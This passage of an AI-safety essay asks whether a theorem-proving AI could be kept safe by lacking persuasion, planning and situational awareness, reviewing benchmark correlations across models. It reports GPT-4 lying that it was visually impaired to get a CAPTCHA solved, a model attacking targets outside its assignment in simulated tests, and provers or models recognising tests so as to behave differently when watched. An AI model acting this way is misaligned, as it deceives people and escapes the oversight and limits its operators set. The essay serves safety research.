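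### Variation and shared architecture

The separation argument starts from people who have mathematical talent but lack other skills. But in psychological research, lacking a skill usually means having less of it than other people. Tests and correlations describe how people differ, so they provide no evidence about abilities that everyone has to about the same degree.

As an extreme example, every mathematician needs a heart, but no study could find a correlation between mathematical talent and number of hearts, because everyone has exactly one. Planning could be similar. Suppose people averaged 100 points on an absolute scale of planning ability, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best non-human animal scored 10. A mathematician two standard deviations below the human average would seem very bad at planning to her colleagues, but she would still score 90. A correlation depends only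 on how far people are from the human average, so it would be the same if everyone scored 900 points higher.

No such scale exists, but the gap it represents is real. A mathematician with weak social skills can promise to review a paper by Friday, guess that a late review will annoy the editor, and write an apology that placates him. No other animal can do anything like this. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) attributes unparalleled human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which language makes possible. The mathematician learned her subject from such a community, which required language and some understanding of her teachers.

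A skill that is poor by human standards may also be enough to do harm, and no study has found a mathematician who can't manipulate people at all. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its time on a problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

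Abilities can vary together across people without sharing an architecture, which also weakens the case for bundling. Aaronson's blog post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes a letter in which Pinker, a psychologist, makes this point. Pinker defends g as a measure of how people differ but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but an engineer can't learn how engines work from that correlation. By the same reasoning, the close correlation between g and school mathematics doesn't show that a machine needs all of g to do mathematics.

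Pinker adds that a few lines of code can recall strings of digits far better than any person, and that old-fashioned AI programs could beat people at vocabulary tests and visual pattern puzzles. In people, scores on these tests correlate with one another and with school results, but the programs lacked the wider ability that such scores indicate in people. A high score that is good evidence of general intelligence in a person can therefore be worthless as evidence of it in a machine.

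### Savant AI and strange intelligence

The premise that whatever is possible in people is possible in machines may well be true, but it gives little support to the separation argument. An exact artificial copy of a socially weak mathematician would also have her language, her ability to plan and her knowledge of people, so a prover that was safe because it lacked these things would have to be unlike any human being.

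Some philosophers expect AI to have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from ours. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's large language models "savant systems". They write a ten-page paper in seconds but invent facts, agree too readily with their users and sometimes behave erratically. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", an AI that matches the abilities of a normal human. She thinks a savant system may become superintelligent without ever passing through this stage, since designers would have no reason to remove a superhuman skill just to make a system more like us.

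The comparison with savants could give the wrong impression of how safe these systems are. Schneider's savant systems deal with many subjects and combine words with images, unlike a specialist such as a calendar calculator. She mentions that GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and told the person that it was visually impaired. So one of her savant systems had some ability to deceive people, an ability that auditors would hope a theorem prover lacked.

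In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop her idea. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weigh them against one another, they reject ranking all minds on one scale. They call a mind "familiar" if its abilities and methods resemble ours and "strange" if they don't. AI is the strangest intelligence people have encountered, because it has a different structure, no evolutionary history and goals that its makers gave it.

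Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program consistently mislabels it. Critics have concluded that the program never understood anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that it responds consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see. People make strange mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

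Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither success at one kind of task nor an absurd mistake shows whether an AI has broad abilities. So a brilliant proof is weak evidence that a system can persuade people. But an auditor shouldn't be reassured if the system fails at something a child could do. She would have to test its planning and persuasion directly.

Their argument is weaker where it relies on human psychology. They write that savants challenge the assumption that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another. But a tendency allows for exceptions, and savants are too few to outweigh the positive correlations between abilities in the general population. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with those correlations. Intelligence could have many dimensions that still mostly vary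 together, as height and arm length do. Finding out whether the abilities of AI systems vary together requires tests on those systems.

### The usefulness of a pure theorem prover

The separation argument also assumes that an isolated talent for mathematics would be strong enough to be useful. Savants offer little support for this assumption, because those with mathematical skills calculate rather than prove theorems. Yudkowsky's shallow prover offers better support, but its usefulness depends on how much of a safety plan consists of proofs.

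Yudkowsky's standard was a "pivotal act", a single feat that would stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He said that if a machine-readable proof could achieve this, finding it would immediately become the most important line of research, but he knew of none. Scientific research in general seemed more dangerous to him. It requires hypotheses about the real world and experiments to test them, and designing experiments is a form of planning. People also have to understand and judge the results.

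To get round this problem, *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a prover to make a fortune in fields such as finance and materials science, then paying for an international agency to monitor dangerous AI research. The prover would help the agency by attacking common forms of cryptography and finding unknown security flaws in software. People would still have to persuade governments to support a ban, and the essay says this last step has received much less thought.

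The essay's proposal makes a pure prover look powerful, but not harmless. A system that breaks cryptography for an agency could do the same for a criminal who stole it. The system wouldn't have to scheme to cause harm, because whoever controls it could do the scheming.

The safety plans need much less than a pivotal act. A narrow prover might be strong enough to prove that a piece of software is secure, because the program itself supplies most of the formal description. Plans that involve an economy or a hospital also need a world model, and an AI would need knowledge about people to write one, which the prover would not need. The separation argument is therefore much more convincing for software than for anything that depends on how people behave.

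### Bundling by necessity and by default

"An AI that proves hard theorems must also be able to persuade" means that no possible machine could prove hard theorems without being able to persuade. "It will be able to persuade by default" means that the usual ways of building a strong prover produce both abilities unless someone works to prevent it. One counterexample would refute the first claim, but the second could still be true if there were several.

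Yudkowsky defends only the claim about what happens by default. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to solve very hard problems "will need" a general kind of search, he objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. Using the comparison with red and blue cars again, he said that someone could in principle build a system that drives only red cars, but that the first red-car driver produced by training will probably be able to drive blue ones too. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, he again says that he considers none of the difficulties he lists impossible to solve in principle, but he thinks people are not on course to solve them in time.

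Aaronson's reply to Pinker includes a good example of bundling by default, though he uses it to defend the idea of superintelligence. He imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations, and who could reasonably ask why anyone would combine such different abilities in one machine. It turned out that a general-purpose computer can do them all. Specialised calculators are still possible, but manufacturers now put general-purpose processors even in washing machines, because that is cheaper than designing a new circuit for each model.

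Past predictions about AI have both underestimated how general systems would become and overestimated how much general intelligence some tasks would need. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many different domains. The language model GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued. But Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't have predicted how little general intelligence AlphaFold 2 would need to work out the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 was trained on a broad range of text and AlphaFold 2 on proteins, which suggests that which abilities develop together in an AI system depends heavily on the training data and the task.

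Engineers can also deliberately depart from the default. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list several ways to limit a dangerous AI, such as restricting its knowledge to one field, reducing the actions open to it, or making sure that it plans only a short way ahead. Their own proposal is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They argue that a system can model agents, including people, without being an agent.

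A Scientist AI would have much of the knowledge needed for persuasion, unlike a narrow prover, and would lack only the inclination to use it. Yudkowsky's objection to the planner that only writes down plans would also apply to the Scientist AI, since someone could use its accurate predictions about people to choose what to tell them. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this risk by keeping the training objective independent of interactions with the real world and restricting the system to hypothetical questions.

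A narrow AI prover could be possible and still never be built because nobody wants to pay for it. For safety plans, that may be almost as serious as mathematical ability being inseparable from general ability. An AI company that wants a better prover will usually start with its best general model, because that is quicker than building a specialist. ARIA's programme had the money for a specialist team and still dropped the idea when general models improved.

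### Situational awareness and information

Neither argument applies well to situational awareness in the AI sense. Planning and persuasion are mainly skills, but a model also needs facts to know what it is and whether it is being tested. However intelligent a system is, it can't deduce from the axioms of arithmetic where its computers are or when its engineers test it.

Suppose a prover receives 1,000 problems, 900 tests and 100 real ones. If the real problems look exactly like the tests, the prover can guess "test" every time and be right 900 times, but it can't tell which 100 are real, so it can't behave well only on the tests. Suppose instead that 30 of the real problems mention a pump and none of the tests do. A prover that had learned this difference could identify those 30 as real with certainty. More intelligence would help it notice the pump, but only because the engineers had let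 that information into the problems.

Engineers may find it hard to keep such clues out. They often test a prover on theorems they already know how to prove, whereas the real problems are unsolved. A prover with access to the mathematical literature could recognise many of the tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues include indexing that literature in their recipe for an expert prover.

Commenters have argued about how much it would help to train a system only on mathematics. One suggested training a theorem prover without any human data, and asked whether anyone thought it would deduce the physical world from the Peano axioms, the basic rules for whole numbers. Another replied that the system would not be completely isolated, because developers have to measure it during training and log in to fix it. A third thought that even computer programs might be safe to include in the training data if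 engineers removed details such as variable names, which can reveal a lot about the programmers.

Ngo thought that a system could solve scientific problems while hardly knowing that it was an AI in training. He argued that nearly every organism has some model of itself because evolution strongly favored having one, and that an AI would be unlikely to acquire one by accident. Yudkowsky replied that a system may not need a model of itself to do science, but may still be so close to having one that training produces it as soon as it is even slightly useful.

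Human studies can't settle this disagreement, because almost everyone who takes an intelligence test already knows these things about themselves. A trait that doesn't vary between people, such as the number of hearts they have, can't be correlated with anything.

The nearest human equivalent may be a shop assistant trying to work out which customers are inspectors from head office. Being observant would probably help. But even the cleverest assistant would have no reason to look for inspectors if she had never heard of them, and a much less clever one would succeed if a colleague had described the inspector's coat.

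## Whether abilities correlate across AI models

Human studies can't show which abilities correlate across AI models, but researchers can test the models directly. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) as a mental test. They then calculate the correlations between benchmark scores and extract a general factor, as psychologists do with people's test scores.

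### A general factor in benchmark scores

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied this method to 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought this factor resembled crystallized intelligence, or acquired knowledge, and found little sign of fluid intelligence, so they preferred to call the factor achievement.

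Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). Among those 19, the first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, compared with about 0.30 between mental tests in people.

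In a larger analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) reported a lower figure, with a single factor explaining 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They extracted a common factor, which doesn't inflate the result as a principal component does.

These figures are hard to compare with human g because the samples of models differ from samples of people. Taken at face value, they suggest that mathematics is more closely tied to other abilities in AI models than in people, which would support the bundling claim.

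### The effect of release dates

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a positive manifold. Suppose that companies release four models in 2023 and four in 2025, with these invented scores:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
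| D | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 2025 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| G | 2025 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| H | 2025 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Within either year, the three abilities are uncorrelated. A 2023 model that scores 40 in mathematics is equally likely to score 20 or 40 in persuasion. But when all eight models are analysed together, every pair of abilities correlates at 0.80, and the first principal component explains 87 per cent of the variance. This happens only because every average rose by 40 points between 2023 and 2025. A psychologist who tested toddlers and teenagers together would also find a large general factor, because the teenagers would score higher on every test.

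Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

### Size, shared data and related models

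Models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in their neural networks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor found in analyses of benchmark scores largely reflects size. Larger models predictably do better on many tasks, but the factor analysis that psychologists use for people does not include a variable for size. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, the dominant factor disappeared.

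AI models have a known common cause of good performance, whereas psychologists still argue about whether people have one. But a common cause doesn't make one ability necessary for another. A large network has the capacity to learn both mathematics and persuasion. A correlation between them doesn't show that the network uses the same methods for both.

Training data can have the same effect. Krakauer points out that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain worked proofs as well as arguments, advice and advertisements. A company that collects more of this text gives its model more examples of each kind. Companies also work to improve their scores on the benchmarks their customers look at, and a company with enough money to do this for mathematics can usually do it for programming and science too.

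The models are not independent of one another either. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which people had made by adapting, merging or compressing a small number of base models. Models with a shared base tend to be similar, so the sample's size makes the results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40 per cent of the variance in scores to model size. They also compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the scores. A structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers it had not been fitted to, but one with no general factor did almost as well.

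Measurement error explains less of the difference between models and people. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that models never tire, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions and very little random error. MMLU has 15,908 questions. If typical human tests have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for error would raise the average correlation between them only from 0.30 to about 0.38.

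Some evidence also suggests that the general factor in models isn't the same as human g. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models pattern puzzles like the Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence in people. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. Some models may have had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them, since they did better when the puzzles were in text. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some abilities usually thought to be correlated in people were uncorrelated in models.

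### The apparent decline of the general factor

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have started to build more specialised models. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks, leaving out the science questions:

| Release period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
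| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, arrived in the last period. If they improved greatly at competition mathematics but not at recalling facts, the correlation between the two abilities would weaken.

But four models are far too few to show this. Even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average in a sample of four, because a few points nearly always line up partly by chance. The figure of 64 per cent is therefore compatible with a weak general factor, a strong one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that the data from this period are too sparse for a statistical test.

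Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is somewhat better. It uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in the earlier period and 77 per cent in the later one, a decline that began before the reasoning models appeared. He attributes the decline to specialisation, but the average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores differ less, and this range restriction weakens correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

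Krakauer also looked for trade-offs in the correlations that remained after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. However, the calculation itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, as these did, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. The average correlation must then be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like.

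Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. The two mathematics benchmarks ended up in different pairs, so skill at arithmetic may be a poor guide to skill at harder mathematics in models, as it is in people. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods.

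### Persuasion

Krakauer's five main benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. They don't test the abilities that matter most to an auditor: persuasion, long-range planning and recognizing when one is being tested. A strong correlation between mathematics and programming is unsurprising, because both require exact reasoning in a formal notation.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, which ranged from a small Llama model of 2024 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In most tests, the model had to persuade another language model, not a person. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general capability with one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. They correlated the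 models' capability ranks with their ranks on each of the eight persuasion tests that gave reliable results.

| Task | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Winning agreement with a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Justifying a choice between two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuading a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewriting a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Getting a listener to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
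| Talking a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Conning a listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| Convincing a listener of a false claim | −0.57 |

In the last figure, more capable models did worse at spreading falsehoods mostly because they were less willing to try. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of defending it in 64 per cent of its answers. When it defended the claim, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game and nearly always refused to play the con artist.

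This is the same difference between ability and inclination that makes shy mathematicians hard to interpret. It is easier to see in AI models, because researchers can count refusals and score the remaining attempts separately. A low manipulation score is no evidence that a model lacks the ability to manipulate.

On the tests that models seldom refused, more capable models were generally more persuasive. With only 15 models, each correlation is uncertain, and the weaker ones could be due to chance. The most capable models were also among the newest, so release date may again explain part of the relationship. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large study with human listeners in which most of the persuasive advantage of larger models disappeared after researchers controlled for basics such as staying on topic. Capability may therefore help mainly by keeping a model coherent. If so, persuasion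 would improve more slowly once every model was coherent.

Which models were most persuasive also depended on the test. The correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.25 across all 15 models and zero among the five most advanced. Persuasion in AI models may therefore be several abilities, each with its own relationship to mathematics. Dementaviciute and colleagues did not use a mathematics benchmark, so these results do not measure that relationship directly.

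### Planning and situational awareness

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 functions, including planning how to rearrange a set of blocks, working out what other people believe, and judging whether a piece of text came from a test or from real use. More advanced models generally did better. But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had very different awareness scores, even though users who compared their answers gave them almost identical ratings.

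Li and colleagues report a difference of 24.2 points between the two. That can't be right for the full benchmark, because all 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1. They compared awareness with a science benchmark but not with a mathematics one. The planning task is short and describes the whole situation in advance, so it reveals little about whether a model could carry out a plan over several weeks.

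A single awareness score may also combine abilities that have little to do with one another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of whether a model recognises that it is being tested in 37 models. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. For example, signs in a model's behaviour that it had noticed a test had little correlation with signs of this that researchers detected inside its network (r = −0.11). A sample of 37 could easily miss a correlation of 0.3, but strong correlations between most of the measures are unlikely. If recognising tests is not one ability, researchers can't give a single figure for how closely it correlates with mathematical ability.

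### Mathematics and other abilities in the leading models

The leading general models now combine exceptional mathematical ability with some of the abilities that worry safety researchers. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability.

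The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. Such an attack takes several steps, so the model must have had some ability to plan.

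Evidence on persuasion has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and people, though models were more persuasive in conversations than with a single message. Six months later, Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) reported that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That study came out before Astra's release, so it doesn't show that Astra is equally persuasive. The closest evidence from a single leading model comes from Dementaviciute and colleagues, who found that Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of their five tests of honest persuasion.

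These results show that broadly trained systems can be strong at mathematics, hacking and persuasion at once, so it is risky to assume that the next general model will have only one of these abilities. But they don't show that mathematical ability requires the other two, because a model trained on text about nearly everything would probably acquire all three even if none helped with the others.

Specialised provers are the obvious exception to the correlation between abilities. AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh and colleagues, 2024), can't hold a conversation, but it solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems after training only on artificial geometry problems.

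AlphaGeometry works in only one branch of mathematics, so it doesn't show how far a specialist in mathematics as a whole could go. Researchers could test this by training two models of the same size on equal amounts of data, one on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and ordinary text, and comparing the hardest theorems each can prove. They could also give a general model extra training in proofs and measure whether its persuasion and planning improve. These experiments would change one thing at a time, whereas a correlation across models from different years and companies compares models that differ in many ways.
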